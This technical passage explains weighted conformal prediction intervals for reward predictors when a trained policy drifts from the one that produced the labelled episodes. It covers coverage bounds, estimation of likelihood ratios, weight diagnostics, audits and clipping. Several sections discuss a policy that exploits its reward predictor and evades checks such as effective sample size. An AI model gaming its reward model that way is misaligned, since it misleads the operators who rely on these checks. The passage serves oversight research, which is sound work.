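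The best score is 1/f(y | x), where f is the density of the grade y given the episode x. The likelihood ratio cancels out of this score, so drift changes how the operator should weight the scores but not which score is best. The operator has to estimate f. Li shows that if the scale is bounded and the true density is at least c everywhere on it, the expected length with an estimated density exceeds the minimum by at most 1/c times the average total error of the estimate.

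Randomising the threshold reduces the number of infinite intervals, though it doesn't change which episodes are at risk. When the new weight is above the limit, Li's rule returns an infinite interval with probability

1 − α − αS / w_new

and a finite one otherwise. In the nine-episode example, a new episode of weight 3 always gets an infinite interval from the standard method, but only 23% of the time from the randomised one. In the 20-step example with 50 labels, the overall share falls from 50% to 27%.

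The improvement comes from giving up excess coverage, since the randomised rule covers exactly 1 − α on average. Because the rule is randomised, two people with the same data can report different intervals for the same episode. For an episode far outside the old policy's range, the probability of an infinite interval approaches 1 − α. At 90% coverage, the rule would then give an infinite interval about nine times in ten, and otherwise a finite interval with almost no evidence behind it.

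### Coverage among the finite intervals

An operator who ignores the infinite intervals, or sends those episodes to the expert, cares only about coverage among the rest. Ying and colleagues point out that this can be below the target even when overall coverage is above it. Let F be the share of intervals that are finite. Infinite intervals never miss, so

overall coverage = (1 − F) + F × (coverage among finite intervals).

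Since overall coverage is at least 1 − α,

coverage among finite intervals ≥ 1 − α/F.

All the misses that the guarantee allows can fall on the finite intervals. If half the intervals are finite, a 90% guarantee ensures only 80% coverage among them. If 10% or fewer are finite, it ensures nothing about their coverage. Ying and colleagues also prove an upper limit on coverage, provided the ratio has a finite second moment. With many labels, this limit is close to the guaranteed minimum, so the minimum is close to the actual coverage.

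Raising the overall coverage target also makes more intervals infinite, which limits how much it raises the lower bound on coverage among the finite ones. In the 20-step example with 50 labels, raising the target from 90% to 95% reduces the share of finite intervals from 50% to 28% and raises that lower bound only from 80% to 82%.

Ying and colleagues demonstrated the effect on simulated regression data. The test inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The calibration inputs had the same standard deviation, but their mean was varied from 0 to 6. The label was a smooth S-shaped function of the input plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictor was a Gaussian process trained on 100 separate points, and the score was its absolute error. They built 90% intervals with exact ratios from 10, 50 or 100 calibration points and repeated each setting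 10,000 times.

Overall coverage stayed above 90%, but as the two means moved apart, the share of finite intervals fell and coverage among them dropped below 90%. This drop appeared larger with fewer calibration points. For this shift, the mean squared ratio is exp(μ²/9), where μ is the distance between the means, so by the rule of thumb, problems start at a distance of about 1.0 for 10 points, 3.9 for 50 and 4.7 for 100.

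Another of their simulations kept the same test distribution but drew 100 calibration points from a narrower distribution centred to one side of it. The results are averages over 5,000 repetitions, and the last column is the floor 1 − α/F.

| Calibration inputs: mean, standard deviation | Finite intervals | Overall coverage | Coverage among finite intervals | Guaranteed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
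| −3, 2 | 73% | 91.5% | 88.4% | 86.4% |
| 3, 2 | 73% | 91.8% | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| −3, 1 | 41% | 94.8% | 87.5% | 75.7% |
| 3, 1 | 40% | 94.8% | 86.9% | 74.8% |

Overall coverage looks better in the last two rows than in the first two only because about 60% of their intervals are infinite. Coverage among the finite intervals is a few points below the target but well above the floor. In all four rows the test variance is more than twice the calibration variance, so the likelihood ratio has an infinite second moment and the upper limit on this coverage doesn't apply.

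Coverage among finite intervals can also rise because the reward predictor is worse. When Ying and colleagues trained the predictor on much noisier data, this coverage rose in simulations where the calibration inputs were more concentrated than the test inputs. The worse predictor made larger errors on the calibration points, which lengthened the intervals. An operator comparing two reward predictors would therefore need to check the width of the finite intervals as well as their coverage.

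These simulations were regression problems with one input and a fixed shift. With rewards, the intervals are infinite for episodes that training has made much more common. If the predictor overrates these episodes, the finite intervals may be mostly for easier episodes, and their coverage could be higher than in the simulations. No experiment in this literature has tested this possibility with a policy trained against its predictor.

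### How far one calibration set can be off

Drift also makes coverage vary more between calibration sets, as in the airfoil experiment. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, found the same for training-conditional coverage on four other public datasets, about wine, abalone, concrete and a power plant. With an 80% target, coverage also had heavier tails for weighted intervals under shift than for ordinary intervals without it. Their upper bound on the coverage shortfall grows with the largest likelihood ratio but contains an unspecified constant, so an operator can't use it to certify a particular set of intervals.

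Pournaderi removes the constant. To be confident that one calibration set gives at least 1 − α coverage, the operator aims for 1 − α + γ instead. For confidence 1 − δ and m calibration episodes, the main term of the margin γ is

√(2σ² log(1/δ) / m), where σ² = α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α) × α × T.

Here T is the average ratio over the fraction α of the new policy's episodes with the largest ratios. This average matters more than the single largest ratio. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the population to about 1%, which gives it a ratio of 21. But at 95% coverage, T is only 5.2, and σ² is about a quarter of what a bound based on the largest ratio would give.

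The margin γ can also make intervals infinite. If it reaches α, the operator is aiming for 100% coverage, and every interval includes every reward. In the example where hard episodes rise from 10% to 50%, T is 5, and Pournaderi's full formula requires 253 labelled episodes for finite 90% intervals with 90% confidence, compared with 54 if the policy had not changed. These numbers are cautious, since rejection sampling needs about 110 labelled episodes for the same assurance in this example. It has to keep 22 episodes, and it keeps a fifth of those labelled.

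#### The lower bound

No choice of threshold can escape the dependence on drift. Pournaderi considers any rule that uses m calibration episodes to set one threshold for all new episodes, including rules that know the ratios exactly. For any pair of policies with a bounded ratio, and for m above a minimum that depends on the ratio, there is some distribution of errors for which the rule's coverage differs from 1 − α by at least

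(1 / (4√2)) × √((1 + χ²) × α(1 − α) / m)

with probability at least 1/4.

The proof constructs two possible worlds that differ slightly in how the errors are distributed. The difference is largest for the episodes with the highest ratios. Those episodes are rare under the old policy, so m labels aren't enough to reliably tell the two worlds apart. A threshold with the right coverage in one world has the wrong coverage in the other, because the new policy produces those episodes often.

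The bound's constant is small. For the hard-episode example with 100 labels and a 90% target, the bound is 0.9 percentage points, while the usual weighted threshold has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points if it misses only hard episodes. The bound's scaling is more informative, since the operator needs 1 + χ² times as many labels to keep the bound at its pre-drift value, and drift shrinks the effective sample size by the same factor.

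The bound describes the worst-case distribution of errors. In a separate paper, Pournaderi simulated three shifts with the same chi-squared divergence, and so the same effective sample size, using 2,000 calibration points and a 90% target. The standard deviation of coverage was 1.1 percentage points for a shift toward inputs with large errors, 1.0 for a shift unrelated to the errors, and 0.8 for a shift toward inputs with small errors.

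#### When the second moment is infinite

If the chi-squared divergence is finite, the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks at a rate of 1/√m, and its distribution approaches a normal distribution. Pournaderi proves that the estimated error distribution used to set the threshold converges at this rate only if the divergence is finite. The result does not require the likelihood ratios to be bounded.

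If the divergence is infinite, coverage still approaches the target, but more slowly. Suppose the probability that a ratio exceeds t falls roughly like t^(−p) under the old policy, for some p between 1 and 2. The coverage gap then shrinks like

m^(−(1 − 1/p)),

apart from a factor that changes very slowly with m. The result also assumes that among the episodes with the very largest ratios, the size of the error is unrelated to the size of the ratio.

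A robot policy with normally distributed actions can reach this regime. If training multiplies an action's variance by s > 2 and leaves its mean unchanged, then p = s/(s − 1). Tripling the variance gives p = 1.5, so the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of labels. Halving the gap then takes about eight times as many labels, instead of four times as many.

The limiting distribution is a stable distribution with infinite variance, rather than a normal distribution, because a few enormous weights dominate the sum. The usual margin, computed from an estimated standard error, gives an operator no valid assurance because the estimated variance of the weights keeps growing as labels accumulate.

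The stable distribution is usually skewed, in a direction that depends on the errors of the episodes with the largest weights. If those errors are larger than the threshold, a high-weight episode raises the threshold, and an unlucky calibration set gives intervals that are far too wide. If nearly all of them are smaller, a high-weight episode lowers the threshold, and the intervals from an unlucky set miss the true reward too often. A policy that has learned to exploit its reward predictor probably falls in the first case, because its most characteristic episodes are the ones the predictor gets wrong.

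Pournaderi's simulation of this regime was an example of the second case. The ratio had p = 1.5, the target coverage was 80%, and 99% of the errors from the extreme part of the shift were below the threshold. As the calibration set grew from 250 to 16,000 points, the spread of coverage shrank like m^(−0.36), close to the predicted m^(−0.33) and clearly slower than m^(−0.5). Even with 16,000 points, one calibration set in twenty had a miss rate of at least 21.7%, although the typical set's miss rate was slightly below the intended 20%.

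When the second moment is finite, as it is for a language model, the normal approximation eventually becomes accurate, but it may need far more labels than any expert could provide. In the 40-step exploration example, one rare episode can still have more weight than a few hundred others combined, much as it can when the second moment is infinite.

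## Estimating the ratios and checking the weights

The coverage guarantee assumes exact likelihood ratios, but many operators have to estimate them. Errors in the estimates can lower coverage even when the usual summaries of the weights show no problem, so operators need to know how reliable the source of the ratios is and what each check can detect.

### Four sources of ratios

The most reliable source for the ratios is a log of the old policy's probabilities, recorded during sampling. If the log reflects the actual sampling settings, dividing the new policy's probabilities by the logged ones gives exact ratios, and the guarantee applies in full.

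Without such a log, the operator can fit a model of the behaviour policy to the old episodes' states and actions, as Taufiq and colleagues did. This may be necessary if the labelled episodes came from people, or from a model whose vendor doesn't report probabilities. Only the denominator of the ratio is then an estimate, but its errors multiply over an episode. A model that overstates the probability of every action by 2% makes the ratio of a 40-step episode too small by a factor of 2.2.

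Fitting the policy is often easier than fitting the reward, because an operator may have a million logged actions and only a few hundred grades. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021) use a similar asymmetry in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, which predicts lower limits on survival times from studies in which some patients are still alive when follow-up ends. The weights depend only on how long each patient's follow-up could have lasted. Researchers know this for every patient, but they observe only some of the survival times.

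A third option is to train a classifier to tell new episodes from old ones. Suppose the training data contain N_old episodes from the behaviour policy and N_new from the target policy, and let c(x) be the probability that an episode x in this pool is new. By Bayes' rule,

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = [N_new × p_target(x)] / [N_old × p_behaviour(x)].

Rearranging gives

w(x) = (N_old / N_new) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

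In the example where hard episodes rise from 10% to 50%, a pool of 300 old and 100 new episodes contains 30 old hard episodes and 50 new ones. The classifier should give a hard episode a 50/80 probability of being new, or odds of 5/3, and multiplying by 300/100 recovers the true ratio of 5. Weighted conformal prediction works without this factor, N_old/N_new, because constant factors cancel.

The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, which is stricter than sorting episodes correctly. Raising c from 0.98 to 0.99 barely changes the classification but roughly doubles the weight. With long texts, a powerful classifier may separate the two policies almost perfectly, which sends the estimated ratios of new episodes towards infinity.

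Least-squares fitting skips the classifier and looks for a function r that is close to w. The mean squared error is

E_behaviour[(r − w)²] = E_behaviour[r²] − 2 E_target[r] + E_behaviour[w²],

because weighting r by w under the old policy gives its average under the new one. The last term doesn't depend on r, so the operator can minimise the other two, averaging r² over old episodes and r over new ones. In the example, this means minimising

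0.1 r_hard² + 0.9 r_ordinary² − 2(0.5 r_hard + 0.5 r_ordinary),

which gives 5 and 0.56, the correct ratios. Foffano and colleagues' regression for starting states and returns also minimises a squared error, but it has known trajectory ratios to fit.

This method is least dependable when drift is strong. A few episodes with enormous ratios then dominate the squared error, and the old sample may contain none of them. The fitted function can also be negative unless the operator prevents it. The operator doesn't know E_behaviour[w²], so they can use the minimised loss to rank two fits but not to measure how far either is from the true ratios.

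These methods don't need an expert to grade episodes, because the ratio depends only on how often each policy produces an episode. The exception is the ratio given the reward, which also depends on the grade. Unlabelled episodes from both policies can train the classifier or the least-squares fit, and those from the behaviour policy can also improve a model of that policy.

The operator can also use unlabelled old episodes to estimate how severe the drift is, if they already have the ratio and know an upper limit B on it. Pournaderi uses a separate sample of these episodes to put confidence bounds on quantities such as the mean squared ratio. With N episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound that is B² × √(log 20 / (2N)) above the sample average. For 10,000 episodes, this margin is 0.3 if B is 5, but 4.9 if B is 20. The largest ratio in the sample can't replace B, because larger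 ratios may not have appeared yet.

### What a wrong ratio can cost

Lei and Candès give the main result on estimated ratios. Let ŵ be an estimate that doesn't depend on the calibration episodes, rescaled so that its average under the behaviour policy is 1. Rescaling doesn't change the intervals. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E_behaviour|ŵ − w|.

The proof has two steps.

1. Imagine a policy that produces each episode with probability ŵ × p_behaviour. These probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so this is a proper distribution, and ŵ is its exact likelihood ratio. If the new episode came from this imaginary policy, the ordinary guarantee would apply and coverage would be at least 1 − α.
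2. The new episode actually comes from the target policy. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is ½ Σ p_behaviour × |ŵ − w|, or ½ E_behaviour|ŵ − w|. Adding the expert's grade leaves the distance unchanged, because the expert grades a given episode the same way in both cases. The event that the interval contains the reward can therefore lose at most this much probability.

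The bound holds even without overlap between the policies, since episodes that the old policy could never produce get infinite intervals.

The bound shows how small errors add up over an episode. For the ten-action agent whose exploration rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2, a fitted model might put the old rate at 0.38. The resulting weights would be exactly right for a policy that takes non-greedy actions 19.2% of the time, but the real new policy takes them 18% of the time. Over 40 steps, the total variation distance between the two is about 8 percentage points, so 90% intervals might have only 82% coverage. An error of this size is typical with about 700 logged actions, or 18 episodes. With 1,000 unlabelled episodes, the typical error in the rate is 0.003 and the possible loss of coverage is about 1 point. This assumes that the model has the right form and is wrong only about the exploration rate.

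The bound also supports least-squares fitting, since the mean absolute error is never larger than the root mean squared error. But an operator can't calculate the bound, because it contains the true ratio. It's also a worst case over all possible prediction errors. If the mistakes in the estimated ratio are unrelated to the predictor's errors, they cause no loss of coverage in large samples.

Coverage can also be approximately right when the ratios are inaccurate, if the predictor is good enough. Taufiq and colleagues use a quantile-based score, which is zero when the reward lies exactly on one of the two predicted quantiles. If the quantiles are correct for every episode, each reward has a 90% chance of falling between them, so the weighted 90% quantile of the scores is close to zero whatever the weights are. Lei and Candès call this property double robustness, because coverage is approximately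 right if either the ratios or the quantiles are accurate. Candès and colleagues prove a similar result for survival times.

In simulations with estimated treatment probabilities, Lei and Candès got almost exactly 95% coverage in all eight settings, with 10 or 100 inputs and 1,000 patients. The ratios were easy to estimate because the true probabilities ranged only from 0.25 to 0.5, so no weight was more than twice another. Double robustness also helps little when a policy trains against a reward predictor, because the predictor is then likely to be wrong on the episodes with large ratios.

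### Why a healthy effective sample size proves little

Many fitting methods smooth the ratio by pulling large values down and small ones up. This makes the weights more even, which raises the effective sample size while the intervals lose coverage.

In the earlier example, where hard episodes rise from 10% to 50%, we assume that prediction errors are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 1 point for ordinary episodes and 5 points for hard ones. Unweighted 90% intervals then cover 95% of ordinary episodes and 45% of hard ones, as before. The table shows large-sample results as the estimated ratio for hard episodes shrinks from its true value of 5 towards 1 and the ratio for ordinary episodes is adjusted to keep the average at 1.

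| Estimated ratio for hard episodes | What 100 episodes are worth | Half-width | Loss allowed by the bound | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 36 | 8.1 | 0 points | 90% |
| 4 | 50 | 7.0 | 10 points | 87% |
| 3 | 69 | 5.6 | 20 points | 84% |
| 2 | 90 | 4.1 | 30 points | 77% |
| 1 (unweighted) | 100 | 3.0 | 40 points | 70% |

An operator who chose between these estimates by effective sample size or interval width would choose no weighting. A low effective sample size is a reason to distrust the intervals, but a high one can mean either that the policy has hardly changed or that the estimate does not reflect the change.

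### Fitting the ratio on the calibration episodes

Lei and Candès's proof needs a ratio estimate that doesn't depend on the calibration episodes. In practice, people often train a classifier on old episodes that include the calibration episodes. In November 2026, Pournaderi showed that this reuse can make coverage vary less between calibration sets than using the true ratio would, if the samples are large and the estimated ratio comes from a correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters.

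Estimated ratios can give better weights than the true ratios. Suppose that 14 of 100 calibration episodes are hard, instead of the expected 10. The true ratios then give the hard episodes 59% of the weight, although hard episodes make up only 50% of the new policy's output. A ratio fitted to the calibration episodes uses the actual share of 14%, so it gives the hard episodes 50% of the weight and corrects for the sampling error. But the fit also adds noise, because it has to estimate the new policy's share from a finite sample, so it improves on the true ratios only if there are enough new episodes.

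The operator may also want a margin of safety for the particular calibration set. A bootstrap estimates the margin by resampling the data and measuring how much the result changes. Pournaderi shows that it has to refit the ratio each time:

1. Draw calibration episodes with replacement, keeping each episode's input and error together.
2. Resample the unlabelled episodes used for the fit in the same way.
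3. Refit the ratio and recompute every weight.
4. Record how much the weighted share of errors below the original threshold has changed, and repeat a few hundred times.

A shortcut bootstrap that keeps the original weights doesn't account for the error in the estimated ratio or for how that error depends on the calibration sample. Pournaderi compared the two bootstraps on a mild simulated shift, in which no true ratio exceeded 1.33. The comparison used 500 calibration points and an 80% coverage target. Each method set a margin intended to leave coverage below the target in 10% of calibration sets.

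| Old inputs used for the fit | New inputs per calibration point | Predicted variance of coverage, compared with the true ratio | Too low, weights fixed | Too low, ratio refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate sample of 500 | 1 | 31% higher | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| calibration inputs | 1/4 | 69% higher | 15.5% | 10.1% |
| calibration inputs | 1 | 9% higher | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| calibration inputs | 4 | 6% lower | 9.2% | 10.6% |
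| calibration inputs | 16 | 10% lower | 8.1% | 9.8% |

With a stronger shift and an unbounded ratio, the largest reduction in variance was under 3%, and even the refitting bootstrap left coverage too low in 11% to 13% of sets. A few heavily weighted episodes caused the excess failures. When their errors are small, they make the threshold too low and the estimated margin too small at the same time.

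An operator with exact ratios has little reason to replace them with estimates. In the stronger-shift simulation, Pournaderi's correction for exact ratios reduced the variance by 20%. The results for fitted ratios also may not hold for a large neural classifier, and if the ratio model has the wrong form, refitting it reproduces the same bias.

### Why rare heavy episodes stay hidden

A calibration set can miss the heaviest episodes altogether, and the weights that remain may then look reasonable. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, calculate how large a sample must be to avoid this. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by weighting draws from another, just as weighted calibration estimates coverage under the new policy. Let

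L = E_target[log w],

which is the KL divergence from the target policy to the behaviour policy. If log w usually stays close to L under the target policy, a sample of about exp(L) is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate.

A typical episode from the new policy has a likelihood ratio near exp(L), so the old policy produces such episodes about exp(L) times less often. A sample of far fewer than exp(L) old episodes will probably contain too few of them, or none.

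The required sample size is about exp(L), but if log w typically varies by s, it can lie anywhere from roughly exp(L − s) to exp(L + s). In the 40-step exploration example, L is 3.14 and s is 2.3, so the central estimate is 23 episodes, with a range from 2 to more than 200. For a language model whose responses have drifted by 7 nats, the central estimate is about 1,100 texts. Under the lognormal approximation s is 3.7, which puts the upper end at about 44,000.

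These central figures are well below the mean squared ratio, which at 7 nats is 1.2 million under the lognormal approximation. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the effect of rare, large ones. But the estimate only starts to work at about exp(L) episodes, and it needs many more to become precise. The explicit part of the error bound falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes.

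Estimating the miss rate can take a larger sample than estimating average coverage. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the sample size needed to estimate a rare event's probability to within a small percentage of its value depends on the KL divergence for the new policy's episodes within that event. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) builds on this result. In the hard-episode example with a 10% miss rate, the formula gives 50 episodes if every miss is a hard episode and about 6 if every miss is an ordinary one. On average, it also takes that many old episodes to see one miss.

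The usual check is to estimate the variance of the weighted average from the sample and stop sampling when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this fails when the sample is missing the draws with large weights, because the remaining weights are close to zero and so is their estimated variance. In their example, each draw is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the weights adjust the distribution to match a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The average weight should be 1. In samples of up to a million draws, its estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even when the average was still far from 1.

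Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, by which importance sampling will probably have passed the variance test. Some pairs need far more draws than that, so a sampler can pass the test too early. The sample size in the theorem is extremely large, however, and the proof doesn't cover measures that normalise the weights, such as the effective sample size. They suspect that those measures have the same problem.

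Their worst case for normalised weights resembles a policy that exploits its reward predictor. Suppose the predictor is accurate on episodes typical of the old policy and wrong on those typical of the new one. With too few old episodes, the estimated coverage is 100% while the real coverage is close to zero. Exact ratios protect the operator because they give a typical new episode such a large weight that its interval is infinite. This protection is lost if a fitted ratio underestimates those weights.

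### Checks from cheapest to most expensive

The operator can run all but the last of these checks before paying for any grades.

The mean weight over all old episodes, labelled or not, should be close to 1, because an exact ratio averages 1 under the old policy. In the hard-episode example, chance moves the mean of 100 weights by about 0.13. A much lower mean suggests that episodes with large weights are missing. If the mean stays away from 1 over tens of thousands of episodes, the probabilities are probably wrong, for example because they were computed at the wrong temperature. The check works only if the ratios include their constant factor. It can't detect errors that leave the mean at 1, so every estimate in the table of shrunken ratios would pass.

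**Largest share of the weight.** Chatterjee and Diaconis propose requiring the heaviest draw's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, to be below a limit such as 0.01. A set of fewer than 100 episodes can't meet that limit, but you can use unlabelled old episodes to find out how many labelled ones would be enough.

They also give a case in which this check fails. Suppose the old policy produces 10,000 kinds of episode equally often, and one of them is an exploit that training raises to half of the new policy's output. The exploit has a ratio of about 5,000 and every other kind has a ratio of 0.5. A set of 300 labelled episodes misses the exploit 97% of the time. When it does, all the weights are equal, so the largest share is 1/300 and the effective sample size is 300. The problem can still be seen in the mean weight, which is 0.5, and in the new episodes, half of which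 have a ratio of about 5,000.

**Effective sample size.** Kish's formula overlooks missing episodes, smoothing errors and any connection between the weights and the prediction errors. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an alternative based on KL divergence,

n / exp(Σ p_i log(n p_i)),

where p_i is the share of episode i. For the nine-episode example this gives 6.2, compared with 4.8 from Kish's formula. It is less sensitive to a single heavy weight, but it uses the same sample and can miss the same episodes.

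Comparing the old episodes with new unlabelled ones is more informative. The mean weight of the new episodes should equal the mean squared weight of the old ones. If the new mean is much larger, the old sample probably lacks episodes with large weights. In the 40-step example, the ratio is 0.04 for a typical old episode and 28 for a typical new one.

**Pareto tail index.** Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, measure how heavy the upper tail of the ratios is by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the M largest of S ratios, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. The distribution's shape parameter k is the tail index. If the probability of a ratio above t falls like t^(−p), then k is 1/p, so the ratios have finite variance when k is below 0.5.

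Weighted averages are very stable when the estimated k is below 1/3. Vehtari and colleagues still get usable results after smoothing the largest weights when k is between 0.5 and 0.7. Their software warns the user when k is above 0.7.

The index is not very informative for a small set of labels. To reduce noise, the method pulls the estimate towards 0.5 with the weight of ten observations. With 50 episodes, M is also 10, so the reported value is the average of the raw estimate and 0.5, and the raw estimate has to exceed 0.9 to trigger the warning. With 10,000 unlabelled old episodes, M is 300 and the adjustment has little effect. Even then, the index extrapolates from the ratios in the sample, so in the exploit example there would be no tail to fit if the sample missed the exploit.

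The **share of infinite intervals** shows whether the intervals will be useful, but not whether the ratios are right. In the hard-episode example with 40 calibration episodes, every hard episode got an infinite interval under the true ratio of 5. If the ratio is estimated as 4, no hard episode gets one, and this apparent improvement is entirely due to the estimation error.

The only direct test of coverage is to have the expert grade a random sample of the new policy's episodes and count how many rewards fall outside their intervals. With the calibration set fixed, the number of misses has a binomial distribution. The table shows how often an audit of 90% intervals would raise an alarm.

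| Episodes graded | Misses that raise an alarm | False alarms at 90% coverage | Alarms at 80% coverage | Alarms at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2% | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% | over 99% |

An audit of 50 episodes will almost certainly detect a ratio that has missed the shift in the running example, where coverage falls to 70%, but it will often fail to detect coverage 10 points below the target. Passing the audit is also weak evidence that coverage is on target. If 5 of the 50 episodes are misses, the number expected at 90% coverage, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that coverage is above about 80%. To conclude with the same confidence that coverage is at least 90%, the operator would need 29 episodes with no misses.

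The audit should sample only episodes with finite intervals, because an infinite interval always contains the outcome. The audit tests only the current policy, so further training can make the result out of date.

An alarm doesn't show whether the ratios are wrong, the expert has become stricter, or the calibration set was unrepresentative by chance. Pournaderi's test compares the weighted distribution of the old errors with the distribution of the fresh ones at every threshold, and uses a bootstrap to judge whether the largest gap is more than chance would produce. A rejection means that the ratios are wrong or the labelling standard has changed. The test can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of errors the same, such as an expert who used to grade some episodes 5 points above the prediction and now grades them 5 points below it.

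## Clipping and smoothing the weights

When a few labelled episodes carry most of the weight, the operator can keep the labels and make the weights more even. Averaging the ratio over trajectories does this without changing the policy that the weights correspond to, but the average is hard to estimate. Clipping is simpler. It replaces every weight above a chosen limit B with B. This reduces the influence of any single episode on the intervals, but the clipped weights correspond to a slightly different policy from the real one, so coverage can fall.

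The alternatives to clipping have similar tradeoffs. They make the intervals depend less on which episodes the expert happened to label, or protect against an unlucky set, but they introduce some bias, require an extra assumption or give a weaker guarantee.

An exact ratio averages 1 under the old policy, and a clipped one averages less. The difference is the lost mass:

lost mass = E_behaviour[max(w − B, 0)] = 1 − E_behaviour[min(w, B)].

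In the example where hard episodes rise from 10% to 50%, clipping their ratio of 5 at B = 3 reduces the average weight to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.8, so the lost mass is 0.2. Coverage can fall by at most 20 points. With the exponential errors assumed earlier, it falls only from 90% to about 87%.

An operator who knows the ratios only up to a common factor can compute the ordinary weighted quantile but can't clip the ratios at B, because the operator can't tell which of them exceed it.

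### Fitting a ratio that is already clipped

In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) work out how much clipping reduces coverage and how to restore the lost coverage. Their method is for an operator who has to estimate the likelihood ratio.

1. Choose a limit B of at least 1 and a family of candidate ratio functions, and clip every candidate at B.
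2. Using unlabelled episodes from both policies, pick the clipped candidate with the smallest least-squares loss.
3. Average the fitted ratio over further unlabelled episodes from the old policy. One minus this average is the estimated lost mass.
4. Compute the weighted quantile with the clipped weights. As the coverage target, use 1 − α plus the estimated lost mass, plus a small margin for the errors in steps 2 and 3.

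An operator who knows the exact ratios can skip the fitting and clip them directly. Step 4 raises the target coverage by the mass lost to clipping. This offsets any loss of coverage because, by the argument behind Lei and Candès's bound, clipping can lower coverage by at most that mass.

An example adapted from Wang and Goel shows what clipping prevents. Suppose the old policy produced one kind of episode once in 100,000 runs, the new policy produces it 5% of the time, and the predictor grades it almost perfectly. Its ratio is about 5,000. One in 200 sets of 500 labelled episodes contains such an episode, which then has 91% of the weight. The 90% threshold falls to that episode's tiny error, and coverage drops to about 5%. Clipping the ratio at B = 5 reduces the episode's weight to 1%. The lost mass is 0.05, so the operator has to aim for 95% coverage instead of 90%.

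The clipping needs to come before the fitting. Suppose the old sample contains no episode of this rare kind and the new sample contains a few. Raising the rare kind's ratio then lowers the least-squares loss without any penalty, so the fitted ratio for that kind is the largest the candidates allow. Because the ratio must average 1, this can push the ratio of every other episode to zero. Clipping after the fit would then leave a weight of B on the rare kind and zero on the rest. If the operator clips the candidates first, raising the rare kind's ratio beyond B doesn't lower the loss any further, and the other episodes get roughly the right weight. Wang and Goel show that, over a range of sample sizes, such a pair of samples has a probability of at least 23%.

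### The guarantee and the labels it needs

The first of their two coverage results concerns the average over calibration sets. If the candidate family contains the true ratio, average coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of calibration episodes. Otherwise, it can fall below 1 − α by an amount the operator cannot measure.

This result has a gap for small labeled sets. The paper's formula for the quantile leaves out the infinite error, but its proof relies on the guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues, which requires it. An operator with few labels should therefore keep the infinite error and give it the new episode's clipped weight.

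The second result concerns one particular calibration set. Let ε be the precision of the estimates, and let the operator raise the target by the lost mass plus 5ε. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, coverage is then at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + 2 × (lost mass) + 12ε.

The upper limit matters because a method could otherwise meet its target by returning very wide intervals. According to the proof, the number of calibration episodes must be at least the larger of

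(16B/ε²) × log(144/(εδ)) and (32B²/ε²) × log(4/δ).

These numbers depend on B but not on the variance of the true ratio, so they stay finite even when that variance is infinite. With B = 5, ε = 0.01 and 90% confidence, the second is about 30 million labelled episodes. The theorem shows how the requirement grows with B, but the requirement is too large for the theorem to certify intervals built from an expert's grades.

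### A ratio with infinite variance

Wang and Goel give an example in which clipping works well. Each episode has one feature x, which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the old policy, and the likelihood ratio is

w = 1/(2√x).

Its average is 1, but its average square is the integral of 1/(4x), which is infinite. The effective sample size therefore shrinks towards zero as a share of the labels. Yet the ratio exceeds t with a probability of only 1/(4t²), so the lost mass is

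∫ from B to ∞ of 1/(4t²) dt = 1/(4B).

With B = 5, the lost mass is 0.05 and a 90% target rises to 95%. Ignoring the shift could lower coverage by up to 25 percentage points. The table shows other choices of B. Its last column gives the number of labelled episodes needed to make every interval finite, assuming the clipped weights add up to their average total and the infinite error stays in the quantile calculation.

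| Limit B | Lost mass | Raised target | Effective share of the sample | Labels for finite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3% | 98.3% | 73% | 194 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 96.3% | 68% | 110 |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 64% | 100 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 92.5% | 54% | 127 |
| 25 | 1% | 91% | 44% | 256 |

Lowering the clipping limit B makes the weights more even but requires a higher coverage target, and B = 5 is close to the best compromise for keeping intervals finite. At a 95% target, an interval is finite if the calibration weights add up to at least 19 times the new episode's weight. That weight is at most 5, so a total of 95 is enough. The clipped weights average 0.95, so a typical set of 100 episodes reaches this total, though an unlucky set could fall short. No ratio in this example is below 0.5, so 190 episodes are always enough.

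An operator with 20 labels is worse off with this method than without it, because more of the intervals are infinite. At B = 5 and a 95% target, the 20 clipped weights add up to 19 on average, so any new episode with a weight above 1 gets an infinite interval. Half of the new policy's episodes have weights that high. Without clipping and with a 90% target, the weight must exceed 2.2, which happens in only about 22% of new episodes.

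Clipping changes only the weights above B, so it can make an infinite interval finite only if B is below the weight at which intervals become infinite. If B is higher than that, the infinite intervals stay infinite and the raised target adds more. The operator with 20 labels could instead clip at about 1.9 and leave the target at 90%. Every interval would then be finite in a typical set, but the lost mass is 0.13, so the guaranteed coverage is only 77%.

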